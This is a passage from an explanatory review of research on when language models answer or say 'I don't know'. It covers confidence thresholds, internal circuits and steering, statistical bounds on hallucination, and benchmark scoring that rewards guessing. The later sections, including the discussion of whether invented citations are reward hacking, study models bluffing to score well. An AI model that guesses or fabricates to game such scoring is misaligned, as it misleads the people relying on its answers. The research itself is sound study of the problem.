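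*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applied this theory to 44 open models. It studied whether a model decides to act, for instance by using a tool, rather than whether it answers a factual question. The test questions include whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room and whether to use one in a dangerously wet room. A fixed rule calculates how much the action would help, which puts every model's criterion on the same scale and avoids the problem of rescaled confidence.

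Within a family of models, larger models had higher sensitivity, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria on opposite sides of zero: one was cautious and the other too ready to act. If abstention works in a similar way, this would help explain why hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience don't follow model size and can change sharply between versions.

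Dong and colleagues could also move the criterion by steering, without significantly changing sensitivity. On a test of when to call a tool, steering raised one Mistral model's call rate from 37% to 55%, while its accuracy fell by about three percentage points. But a model's criterion on the researchers' own questions didn't consistently predict its criterion on other tests, so a model may not have one general level of caution.

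### Why verbal confidence predicts abstention

After phase 1, Kumaran and colleagues also showed each model its own answer and asked it to rate its confidence on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings predicted abstention in phase 2 about as well as the token probabilities did, and using both gave better predictions than either alone. But the ratings were poor at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC between 0.53 and 0.60, compared with 0.63 to 0.75 for the rescaled token probabilities.

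If a model abstains whenever its verbal confidence is low, its verbal confidence will predict abstention no matter how poorly it tracks correctness. For example, random confidence ratings would predict abstention perfectly if the model abstained whenever the rating fell below a fixed threshold.

Another possibility is that verbal confidence partly reflects the model's readiness to commit to an answer, not only the evidence for it. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested this by showing models their earlier answers and asking whether to give each one to a user or to say "I don't know". Across 46 combinations of model, dataset, prompt and rating scale, verbal confidence predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.16 higher on average. The AUROC of token probabilities did not differ reliably between the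 two.

Kumaran then removed from the verbal ratings everything that the token probabilities could predict. If the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness, the remainder should predict nothing. In four models that answered without reasoning first, the remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but not correctness (median 0.49, about chance). This supports the second explanation, as long as the token probabilities capture most of the model's evidence about its answer. If so, a rating of "almost certain" better predicts whether the model will keep its answer rather than abstain than whether the answer is right.

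### Other prompts and newer models

The four-phase study used models from 2024 and 2025, which chose from a list of options without reasoning first. It included none of the late-2026 models compared on AA-Omniscience, so it is still unknown how much of the spread between those models comes from differences in confidence and how much from differences in thresholds.

Its abstention rates also depend on the cautious prompt. In the follow-up, GPT-4o declined to commit to 72.2% of its SimpleQA answers under a similar warning, but only 34.6% when Kumaran removed the warning. The model and its earlier answers were the same in both cases, which suggests that the warning mostly changed the confidence threshold.

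The follow-up also covered four reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Flash and gpt-oss-120b, and one set of difficult questions without answer options. In all 16 combinations of model and dataset, the models abstained more often on wrong answers than on right ones, by 5 to 26 percentage points, so the abstentions were informative but far from reliable. Verbal confidence again predicted abstention better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations.

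There is also some evidence that newer models adjust their thresholds to the stakes. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) gave GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Mistral Medium three tasks, each with two possible answers, such as deciding whether a sentence was positive or negative. Some prompts included a warning that one answer carried a high risk.

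The arithmetic is much the same as for abstention. If wrongly answering "positive" loses 3 points and wrongly answering "negative" loses 1, a model should answer "positive" only when it puts the probability of "positive" above 3/(3 + 1), or 75%. All three models shifted their criterion in the right direction for the warning, even though the prompt had no instructions on how to adjust. They had no option to abstain, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about when they would say "I don't know".

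## What happens inside the network when a model answers or declines

Researchers study how a network produces an answer or an "I don't know" by tracing which of its parts make each more likely as the model predicts the next word. Confidence and thresholds only summarise the resulting behaviour.

Most language models are transformers, which pass text through a stack of layers. Each token has its own list of numbers, called the residual stream. In every layer, attention heads add information from other tokens to the stream, then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer processes the result and adds its own output. After the last layer, the network turns the stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

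### The commit-abstain margin

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, studied the moment just before a model writes the first word of its reply. They listed 17 words that typically open an abstention, such as "Unfortunately", "Unclear", "Cannot" and "I" (as in "I don't know"), and counted every other token as the start of an answer. Their measure is

margin = highest logit of an answering token − highest logit of an abstaining token

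A positive margin means the best answering token is more probable than the best abstaining one. On one question with no known answer, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, which made the answering token about 26 times as probable, and the model answered.

The sign of the margin matched whether the model answered or abstained in its full reply in 97.6% of cases, even though the first word alone can be ambiguous. For example, "I" can open an abstention or an answer such as "I think it was 1912". In most of the mismatches, the model began as if to answer and then abstained.

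Because heads and MLP sublayers add their outputs to the stream, the margin splits into a sum:

margin = κ + v₁ + v₂ + … + v_K

Here v_k is the contribution of component k, positive if it favours answering and negative if it favours abstaining, and κ collects a few leftover terms. v_k covers only the component's direct effect on the final scores, not its indirect effect through later layers.

Nguyen and colleagues computed the margin for ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on three sets of questions, half of them unanswerable. The unanswerable questions in KUQ are ones nobody knows the answer to, those in SQuAD 2.0 aren't settled by the accompanying passage, and those in MuSiQue need several documents, one of which is missing. The table averages results across the three sets. AUROC here measures how well the margin ranks answerable questions above unanswerable ones, and an asterisk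 marks a figure calculated from the published rates.

| Model | Leaned towards answering (unanswerable questions) | Leaned towards abstaining (answerable questions) | Abstention rate* | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 11% | 45% | 67% | 0.82 |
| Phi-4 14B | 16% | 37% | 60% | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21% | 46% | 62% | 0.81 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 24% | 29% | 53% | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26% | 16% | 45% | 0.88 |
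| Llama 3.2 3B | 32% | 39% | 54% | 0.72 |
| Phi-4-mini 4B | 32% | 21% | 45% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 34% | 27% | 46% | 0.76 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 36% | 9% | 37% | 0.88 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 41% | 25% | 42% | 0.75 |

Of the ten models, Qwen 9B looks the most reliable on unanswerable questions. It leaned towards answering just 11% of them, compared with 41% for Gemma 4B. However, it also leaned towards abstaining on 45% of the answerable questions. Some of those abstentions may have been sensible on KUQ, where a model can lack a fact that others know, but in the other two sets the text contained the answer.

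Qwen 9B, Ministral 3B and Phi-4-mini separate the two kinds of question about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.81 or 0.82, but their abstention rates are 67%, 53% and 45%. Most of that spread probably comes from where zero falls on each model's scale of margins. The same distinction between sensitivity and criterion therefore appears in the network's scores before it writes anything.

### Finding the components responsible

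To find which components produce the margin, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied each candidate component's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1. They trained only the gates and kept the model's weights fixed. To save computation, they gated only 72 to 87 components per model, chosen by how much each one's contribution differed between answerable and unanswerable questions.

The researchers first trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then trained the resulting gates further in two separate runs. One run added pressure to open every gate, and any component whose gate stayed closed counted as abstention-promoting. The other added pressure to close every gate, and any component whose gate stayed open counted as commitment-promoting. Components whose gates followed the pressure in both runs counted as irrelevant. The researchers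 repeated the whole procedure from ten random starting points and kept a component only if it had the same role in at least eight.

The remaining components form the Commit-Abstain Circuit, which contains between 2.0% and 11.8% of a model's attention heads and MLP sublayers, with a median of 5.2%. The sum of these components' contributions alone has the same sign as the full margin in 88% of cases. Quadrupling the number of gated candidates in three models added no more than three components to any circuit, so the circuits aren't small just because few candidates were gated.

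The names of the two groups are misleading because the procedure sorts components by the kind of question on which their contribution is larger, not by whether they push towards answering or abstaining overall. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of a component that adds about 0.3 to the margin on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones. It pushes towards answering in both cases, but it counts as abstention-promoting because the model does better with its gate closed. By the same logic, the "commitment-promoting" components help to tell answerable questions from unanswerable ones.

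### Early commitment and weak correction

Contributions towards answering build up through the first 80% of the layers, even on questions the model goes on to decline. On those questions, the margin in favour of answering then falls sharply. On unanswerable questions the model answers, the margin keeps rising until about 90% of the way through, then falls, but not far enough for the model to decline. The positions of the components fit this pattern. By 70% of the depth, the average model has 2.5 commitment-promoting components for each abstention-promoting one, and the ratio is above 1 in all ten models.

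Nguyen and colleagues conclude that models answer unanswerable questions because the correction comes late and is too weak. They tested this by removing and amplifying components, but the results only partly support their conclusion.

Removing the components that promote abstention switched 17.1% of decisions from abstaining to answering and 7.8% the other way. This difference would be expected if the components suppress answering, but more than half of the switches to answering came from Llama 3B and Phi-4-mini. In the other eight models, about 9% of decisions switched in each direction.

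Removing the commitment-promoting components lowered the AUROC by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.07 when the same number of random components were removed. In nine of the ten models, it also switched more decisions from abstaining to answering than from answering to abstaining. Removing components that promote commitment should have the opposite effect, so these components may instead help the model recognise unanswerable questions.

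Amplification gave a clearer result at moderate strength. Multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three made models lean towards answering fewer unanswerable questions (20%, down from 30%), but it also raised false abstentions from 32% to 42%. Amplifying the other group had roughly the opposite effect.

At ten times the normal strength and above, the commitment-promoting components almost eliminated false abstentions, while the abstention-promoting ones lost most of their effect. Nguyen and colleagues take this as a sign that the corrective signal is weak in itself. A simpler explanation is that the amplified output overwhelms everything else in the stream at such strengths. Because all but 17 words count as the start of an answer, a network that opened its reply with nonsense would be recorded as answering. The order of events has better support than the claim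 that the corrective signal is intrinsically too weak.

### What a trained policy gains

If the circuit contains information that the final margin loses, a better rule for combining its contributions should improve the model's decisions. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict from those contributions whether a question was answerable, and had the model abstain when the predicted probability was too low. The share of correct decisions to answer or abstain rose from 69.2% to 81.4%. A network trained on the same number of random components reached only about 69%, so the gain doesn't come from training alone.

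Another detector, HaMI, which uses whole layers of activity instead of selected components, reached 79%. The circuit is therefore a compact source of the information, but not the only one. The new policy also beat the plain margin on two sets of questions it wasn't trained on, by an average of 6.9 points across twelve models, including one with 27 billion parameters and one with 35 billion.

The method was meant to explain hallucination, but most of the improvement came from the models declining fewer answerable questions. The share they declined fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Given the overall accuracy, the share of unanswerable questions that they answered must have fallen only from about 30% to 24%.

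### Familiar names and a default to decline

In an earlier account, by contrast, the model declines unless something stops it. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, examined Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, released in October 2024. They approximated its MLP layers with 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced how these features activate or inhibit one another.

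One test case was Michael Batkin, a name the model doesn't recognise. When the researchers gave the model the start of a sentence about the sport he plays, with no chat formatting, it continued with "pickleball". When they asked it about his sport as a chat assistant, it replied that it could find no record of him.

In the chat setting, a group of "can't answer" features are active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen them. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known people and known answers inhibit the "can't answer" group, and the model replies "Basketball". When the researchers artificially activated the known-answer features for the unfamiliar name Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport. When they suppressed those features for Jordan, it sometimes gave replies such as "Underspecified".

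The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous image recognition paper he didn't write. Some of the known-answer features were weakly active, apparently because his name was familiar, although the model had not linked it to a paper. Suppressing these features strongly enough made the model decline to answer.

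Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar features in Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 models. One feature in Gemma 2 2B responds to real names such as LeBron James and the film *12 Angry Men*, and another responds to unknown ones such as "Wilson Brown" and "20 Angry Men". Strengthening the second feature made the chat version decline almost all of 100 questions about unknown people, films, songs and cities. It also made later attention heads attend less to the name. The model normally retrieves facts about a name through this attention.

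The researchers found these features in the base model, before chat training, but the same features also controlled abstention in the chat version. Chat training seems to have connected an existing signal of familiarity to a new behaviour, declining to answer. This fits the Batkin example, where the same model guessed when completing plain text and abstained when answering as an assistant.

In both accounts, answering and abstaining depend on competing signals, and a model can hallucinate even when a signal against answering is present. The accounts differ on the starting point. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the default is to decline and familiarity overrides it, while in the ten open models a lean towards answering builds up first and a correction follows.

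Both accounts could still be right. The commit-abstain margin counts only direct effects on the final scores, so an early component that switched off a later "can't answer" signal would hardly show up at its own layer. The studies also concern different failures. Nguyen and colleagues excluded wrong answers to answerable questions, but the Karpathy error and the errors on AA-Omniscience are of that kind. The familiarity account is therefore more relevant to the differences described earlier, although neither study covers the late-2026 models.

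The evidence for the familiarity account is also narrower. Lindsey and colleagues obtained satisfying explanations for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published cases are the successes. Some interventions failed; for example, activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Many other effects required unusually strong interventions. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they found only part of the mechanism.

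### Steering a model to abstain

Lim and colleagues looked for a single direction in a model's activity that produces abstention, whatever the reason for it. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B on questions with missing evidence, unsolvable maths problems and questions with false premises. For each set, they took the difference in average activity between unanswerable and answerable questions. They then extracted the component that the three resulting directions have most in common.

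Adding this shared direction made the models abstain on 78% to 100% of answerable questions that they had previously answered, and on 88% to 93% of trivia questions from a separate set. Adding a random direction of the same size never made them abstain on more than 13% of the questions in any set. Subtracting the shared direction cut abstention from 100% to between 7% and 22% on unanswerable questions that the models had declined.

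The direction for refusing harmful requests partly overlaps with the abstention direction. Their cosine similarity ranges from 0.25 to 0.68, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Steering with each direction also produces different replies. When asked who had children with both Julius Caesar and Mark Antony (Cleopatra), Llama replied under abstention steering that there was no record of such a person, and Gemma called it a trick question. Under safety steering, Gemma replied that it had to be helpful and harmless. However, subtracting the abstention direction also weakened refusals of harmful requests.

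The Cleopatra replies also show that steering can make a model abstain even when it knows the answer. In Qwen, most of the extra abstentions still included an attempted answer.

It is less clear how much the different kinds of abstention have in common. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* used closely matched pairs of questions, such as who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* and who wrote the invented novel *Starlight Reverie*. In Qwen3-4B, directions from matched pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from unrelated datasets, which also pick up differences in topic and style. The directions for ambiguous questions and for missing knowledge had a cosine similarity of only 0.16, compared with 0.24 to 0.57 between directions from the three sets that Lim and colleagues used.

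Successful steering shows that a direction can cause abstention, but not that it usually does. The interventions are often far outside the normal range. Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as large as the residual stream, and Lim and colleagues used vectors about 65% of its typical size in Llama and Qwen. Their Gemma result is more convincing because 5% was enough. The same doubt applies to Kumaran and colleagues' confidence steering in Gemma 3 27B.

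Removing a signal is a better test of whether a model normally relies on it. When Ferrando and colleagues altered the weights of Gemma 2 2B so that no component could write to the unknown-entity direction, the model declined to answer far fewer questions about unknown entities. This is good evidence that the direction contributes to ordinary abstentions, at least in that small model.

### What probes detect

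Researchers can train a simple classifier, called a probe, on a model's internal activity to predict, for instance, whether a question is answerable. If the probe is right where the model's replies are wrong, the network apparently contains information that it doesn't use. This gap also appears in vision-language models.

Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested probes in five models on SelfAware, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions. The probes separated the two with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.99, compared with 0.54 to 0.67 for classifiers that used only the model's token-probability confidence. But a classifier that used only the words of the question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions are often philosophical and the answerable ones are not. Much of the probes' success may therefore come from recognising a type of question.

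Wagner repeated the test on real questions from Reddit, half of which rested on a false premise. The words alone now gave an AUROC of only 0.59, and the probes fell to between 0.69 and 0.73. Confidence was little better than chance, at 0.50 to 0.58. Asking the models directly whether the premise was sound gave at best 0.67. So the models have an internal signal that their replies don't fully reflect, but it is much weaker than the SelfAware results suggest.

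This problem affects part of the evidence for the Commit-Abstain Circuit. In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) found that wording alone separates the answerable and unanswerable questions in KUQ with an AUROC of 0.94. Wording did no better than chance in their version of MuSiQue, which pairs each question with two nearly identical contexts. The circuit study's margins did well on MuSiQue (0.80 to 0.91), so its results there are harder to attribute to wording.

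Detecting an unanswerable question is also different from detecting a missing fact. In Wagner's tests, the answerability probe gave almost the same results for answerable questions whether the model got them right or wrong. Missing facts may be harder to detect when the wrong answer follows a familiar association. According to *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025), internal activity mainly reflects whether the model is recalling stored associations, not whether the result is true. For hallucinations that followed familiar associations, as in the Karpathy case, detectors for LLaMA models had an AUROC of only 0.48 to 0.69.

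Even a good probe doesn't automatically lead to better abstention. Kamiński and colleagues used probes to decide when four models should abstain, which raised the share of questions the models handled correctly by 15 to 21 percentage points. A one-line instruction to abstain when unsure beat the probes by another 5 to 9 points. In the two models they analysed further, the probe's threshold didn't work across different kinds of question. It triggered abstention on at least 94% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Within most sets, though, the probe still ranked unanswerable questions above answerable ones more often than chance.

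## Why pretraining and accuracy scoring favour guessing

Language models can carry a signal that a name is unfamiliar and still invent a fact about it when they complete plain text. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Adam Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, offer a two-part statistical explanation. The first part is a proof that pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, produces a base model that will make certain kinds of false statement. The second is that most tests developers use to compare finished models reward a guess over "I don't know". A later version of the paper appeared in *Nature* in 2026.

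### From writing text to judging it

The proof connects writing valid text with a task that looks easier, judging whether a given text is valid. It divides a set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. Kalai and colleagues assume that the training data contain no errors, which favours the model because false statements in the data would probably lead it to make more errors. The base model gives each text x a probability p̂(x), and its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to texts in E.

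Now set the model a test called Is-It-Valid. Half of the test items come from p, the distribution of the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. Any language model can take this test if its probabilities serve as the answers: a text counts as "valid" when p̂(x) is greater than 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and as "error" otherwise. The share of items that the model gets wrong is err_iiv. For any base model,

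err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

The term |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, so it is small when errors far outnumber valid texts. The last term, δ, measures a weak form of miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability the model gives to the texts it classes as valid and the total probability of those texts in the training distribution.

The proof adds up the two kinds of mistake on the test. An error that the model classes as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice as much. The other mistakes are valid texts that the model classes as errors because it gives them low probabilities. If these texts are common in the training distribution, the model must also write low-probability texts often, because their total probability under the model is within δ of their total in the training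 distribution. The valid texts among them can account for a probability of at most |V|/|E|, so the rest of the total goes to errors.

If the training data never mention a person's birthday, a model with no other evidence gives each of 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is below the cut-off of 1/364, so the model classes every date as an error. It misclassifies only the true date, which makes up half of the test, so err_iiv is 0.5. No date is above the cut-off, so δ is zero. The bound is therefore 2 × 0.5 − 1/364, or 99.7%. The model's actual error rate is 364/365, which is also 99.7%.

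The same inequality holds when the model responds to prompts, except that |V|/|E| becomes the largest number of valid responses for any prompt divided by the smallest number of erroneous responses for any prompt.

Spelling follows patterns that a good model can learn, so err_iiv is low and the bound allows a low error rate. Other mistakes occur because the model is badly suited to the task. A trigram model, which predicts each word from the previous two, can't tell whether "was completely out of" should be followed by "her mind" or "his mind", because "She" or "He" is too far back. If both are equally common, it gets at least half of such sentences wrong. DeepSeek-V3's failure to count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is probably of this kind, since the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 spelled the word out and counted correctly. A better model can fix these mistakes, but no model can work out a birthday that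 isn't in its data.

### Facts that appear only once

To estimate how many such facts a model will be missing, Kalai and colleagues use the singleton rate, sr, which is the number of prompts answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number of training examples, N. "I don't know" responses don't count as answers.

The idea goes back to Alan Turing. Remove one example at random from a collection of facts. The chance that its fact appears nowhere in the rest is exactly the share of examples whose fact occurs once. This share is therefore a good estimate of the chance that the next fact will be new. For arbitrary facts, where no pattern links the question to the answer, the following bound holds with a probability of at least 99%:

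err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here min|E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers to any prompt, which is 364 for birthdays. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in training, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The exact bound depends on the amount of training data. With δ at zero, it is 18% for 100 million examples but about 8% for one million, because the third term alone then subtracts nearly 12 percentage points. The bound can't be raised much, since the paper also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is barely above the singleton rate.

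Adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't remove the problem, because the theorem already allows for text that includes abstentions. A calibrated base model learns to abstain about as often as the writers of that text did, but they abstained when they didn't know the answer themselves, which doesn't indicate which facts the model will fail to learn.

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested an earlier form of the bound, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024. They trained simple models, which predict each item from the one before, on 10,000 film facts, each listing an actor, a co-star, a title, a director, a genre and a year. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0% to 100%, the share of false statements rose from about 0% to about 50%. That is half of what the singleton rate alone would suggest, but the bound also subtracts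 miscalibration, which rose as well.

Miao and Kearns then deliberately made models miscalibrated by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut false statements by up to 40% without a loss of accuracy, and the reduction was statistically significant in six of eight configurations. This is good evidence that both singletons and calibration affect how often models make false statements, although the experiments used small models or fine-tuning on artificial data rather than full-scale pretraining.

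The restriction to arbitrary facts matters because models can infer some other facts. As Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) explain in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, a model has to have read that *The Shining* came out in 1977, but it can work out that 2.345754 is less than 8.754. AA-Omniscience and SimpleQA mostly test arbitrary facts. Scientific discoveries fall in between, because existing knowledge makes some unseen statements more plausible than others. In experiments on materials and gene regulation, Uzunoglu and colleagues found that models trained on more one-off facts made more correct discoveries. If half of a model's plausible new conjectures are true, it will make, on average, one false statement for every discovery. A model that never went beyond its training data would avoid those errors but also miss the discoveries.

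### Why the bound doesn't cover every later system

The term δ limits the theorem to models that are calibrated in the sense used in the proof. Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimises cross-entropy loss, which penalises a model for giving low probability to text that actually occurs. If a model gives too much total probability to the texts above the cut-off, scaling all of those probabilities down by the same factor, and the rest up to compensate, would lower the loss. The loss would fall by exactly δ per unit of scaling, so when rescaling can no longer lower the loss much, δ is near zero.

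A model that always says "I don't know" makes no errors, which is consistent with the bound because its δ is large. In the birthday example, suppose the training distribution always gives the date, but the model always says "I don't know", which also counts as valid. "I don't know" is then the only text above the cut-off, with a probability of 1 in the model and 0 in the training distribution, so δ is 1 and the bound is below zero. Kalai and colleagues describe a more useful example, a system that looks up answers in a fixed database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise abstains. They conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models.

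This δ compares the text a model writes with its training text, whereas the calibration error that researchers usually report for answers compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. A model that answers what it knows and otherwise abstains could have a large δ, because "I don't know" is rare in its training text, and still be perfectly calibrated on the answers it gives. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model whose answers are well calibrated and rarely wrong.

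However, giving up calibration in the δ sense isn't enough to prevent false statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, used the 2024 version of the theory, which assumes that true statements are rare and that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. They proved that any model, calibrated or not, that gives probability to statements outside its training data will, with high probability, give some to false ones. More training data can't solve this as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The result fits Kalai and colleagues' examples of error-free systems, which repeat stored answers, calculate or abstain.

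Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the incentive explanation altogether. They argue that a transformer has to keep producing text, has "no internal mechanism for withholding output", and so can't choose between guessing and declining. But "I don't know" is also text, and some models produce it on more than half of the questions in a test. Ackermann and Emanuilov partly anticipate this objection by calling learned abstention just another pattern of words. If it were only that, abstentions would have little to do with what a model knows. Yet Kumaran's follow-up study found that abstentions were more common on questions the model otherwise got wrong than on those it got right, and signals of familiarity inside the network help to control them.

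Their own evidence comes from an external "Licensing Oracle", which checks claims against a structured body of facts and forces the system to abstain when a claim fails. Its success shows that an outside check can prevent false answers within the domains it covers, but it doesn't rule out reducing them through training.

### Guessing under right-or-wrong scoring

After pretraining, developers train models further and could in principle teach them to decline. Kalai and colleagues argue that accuracy scoring works against this. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, and a wrong answer or an abstention earns 0. If the best available answer has probability p of being right, then

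expected score of guessing = p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

expected score of abstaining = 0

Since p is never negative, the expected score for guessing is never lower than for abstaining, and it is higher whenever the answer has any chance of being right. This holds however good the model is and whether or not its confidence is calibrated. It also holds for models that can search, because guessing still has the higher expected score when a search finds nothing useful.

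The argument matters only if influential tests score answers this way. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks in 2025, and nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The nine include the multiple-choice tests GPQA and MMLU-Pro; Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions; and SWE-bench, where a model's change to a piece of software either passes the tests or fails.

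The exception, WildBench, has a language model grade replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Its instructions still suggest that "I don't know" could score lower than a fair reply with made-up facts. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four other widely used benchmarks: HellaSwag, HumanEval, GSM8K and the original MMLU.

*The Missing "I Don't Know"* distinguishes two ways benchmarks can influence a model. A developer may use a benchmark's questions and scoring as a reward during training, in which case the incentive acts on the model directly. Perhaps more often, a developer compares several candidate models on benchmarks and releases the one that scores best. A candidate that guesses then has an advantage even if nobody trained it to guess.

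Some leaderboards have changed since the survey. Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index now rewards abstaining, but only through the 5% weight it gives to non-hallucination.

### Stating the penalty in the question

A penalty for wrong answers removes the automatic advantage of guessing, and many human exams have used one. Kalai and colleagues propose also stating the penalty in the prompt, which the *Nature* version calls an open rubric. For instance, the instructions might be that a mistake loses three points, so the model should answer only if it is more than 75% confident. The researchers want existing benchmarks to adopt such instructions because separate hallucination tests compete for attention with the main leaderboards.

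Stating the scoring rule also makes comparisons fairer. If a benchmark deducts points without saying so, the prompt gives a model no basis for deciding how cautious to be, and the ranking depends partly on whether its developer happened to choose a confidence threshold close to the one the penalty implies. With a stated rule, one model could in principle be the best at every penalty, by guessing when there is no penalty for mistakes and declining more often as the penalty rises. Kalai and colleagues call this ability behavioural calibration. Researchers can check it by comparing a model's right and wrong answers across thresholds, without asking for a confidence figure.

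The *Nature* version adds an experiment with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA. The researchers applied a consistency check, which treats disagreement between a model's answers as a sign of guessing. The check reduced errors but also lowered ordinary accuracy, from 0.49 to 0.42 for GPT-5. When the prompt stated the rubric, the same method improved scores. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, GPT-5's score rose from 0.18 to 0.30, so its right answers outnumbered its wrong ones by 30 per 100 questions instead of 18. A developer choosing by accuracy would therefore reject a check that improves scores under the stated rubric.

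At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero, the score for always abstaining. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that a model gave more than one wrong answer for every three right ones. Fewer than 75% of its attempted answers were right, although it was told to answer only when more than 75% confident. At a penalty of 9, fewer than 90% were right. The models answered too often at both levels, even though they were told the penalty for a mistake.

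The experiment clearly shows the incentive for one method, but it doesn't show that any laboratory has rejected such a method because of its effect on accuracy. Laboratories might also hesitate because a consistency check needs extra computation and misses mistakes that a model makes every time. Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow* accepts that confidence thresholds would reduce hallucinations but argues that the user experience would suffer. If so, developers would have a commercial reason to prefer models that answer, whatever the benchmarks reward.

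### The same benchmarks, very different models

The incentive argument predicts a general lean towards guessing, which fits the low abstention rates of most models when AA-Omniscience launched.

Shared benchmarks can't explain why models differ so much, though. Google and OpenAI both publish accuracy results and compete on the same leaderboards, but Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2 Astra are at opposite ends of the range on AA-Omniscience. A change in public benchmarks is also unlikely to have caused the sudden drop in hallucination rate between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

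Differences in knowledge don't explain the spread either. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), a test of questions about people, places and other entities, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B each gave replies that matched the reference descriptions 38.8% of the time. Llama hallucinated on 30.0% of the questions and Gemma on 58.7%. Each reply counts as matching, hallucinated or abstaining, so Llama must have abstained on about 31% and Gemma on less than 3%. Both are small open models, and their developers faced much the same public tests.

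A 2026 forum post, *Paper close reading*, raises a related objection. If benchmarks reward guessing and developers train models to do well on them, why do leading models hallucinate less as their scores rise? The question is a good one, although the writer had read only the abstract and introduction of the OpenAI paper. The writer also repeated the paper's question about Adam Kalai's birthday. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 said they didn't know, while DeepSeek's current chat model invented a date three times in a row. It said it didn't know when the prompt offered that option.

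Part of the answer may be that guessing often adds very little accuracy. For instance, o4-mini's extra answers made it only two points more accurate than gpt-5-thinking-mini, a gain that a developer can give up fairly easily. Abstaining lowers accuracy more when a model can't separate its good answers from its bad ones. The consistency check lowered GPT-5's accuracy by seven points because it also held back correct answers. Better separation would therefore weaken the incentive to guess, even if the scoring stayed the same, because a model could withhold its worst guesses and lose few correct answers.

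Kalai and colleagues' argument could also fit the differences if some laboratories pursued accuracy harder than others or gave more weight to their own hallucination tests. That is plausible, but they don't measure it. Another possible cause, suggested in the forum post, is that human raters and the models that grade answers in training can mark plausible falsehoods as true. A developer with better graders would then reward fewer false answers, even with the same scoring rule.

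Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and incentives as causes but do not separate them by experiment. Naboulsi tried to separate them by putting 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine to open models at several stages of training. A third of the questions had well-known sources, a third had real but obscure ones, and a third had none. A model is unlikely to produce a correct citation in either of the last two groups, so if missing knowledge were the only cause, the model should invent citations about equally often in both. If training rewards answers that look well sourced, the rates should differ, because an honest answer looks different in each group.

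Post-training raised the rate of invented citations from 4.8% to 56.7%, but the rise was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the incentive to invent them would be strongest. Asking for citations also sharply increased invention in the post-trained models, but not generally in base models. That fits the incentive account, but it could also be because post-trained models have learned to follow instructions, including requests for citations. Naboulsi concludes that proving the incentive account would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

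## How post-training changes a model's willingness to decline

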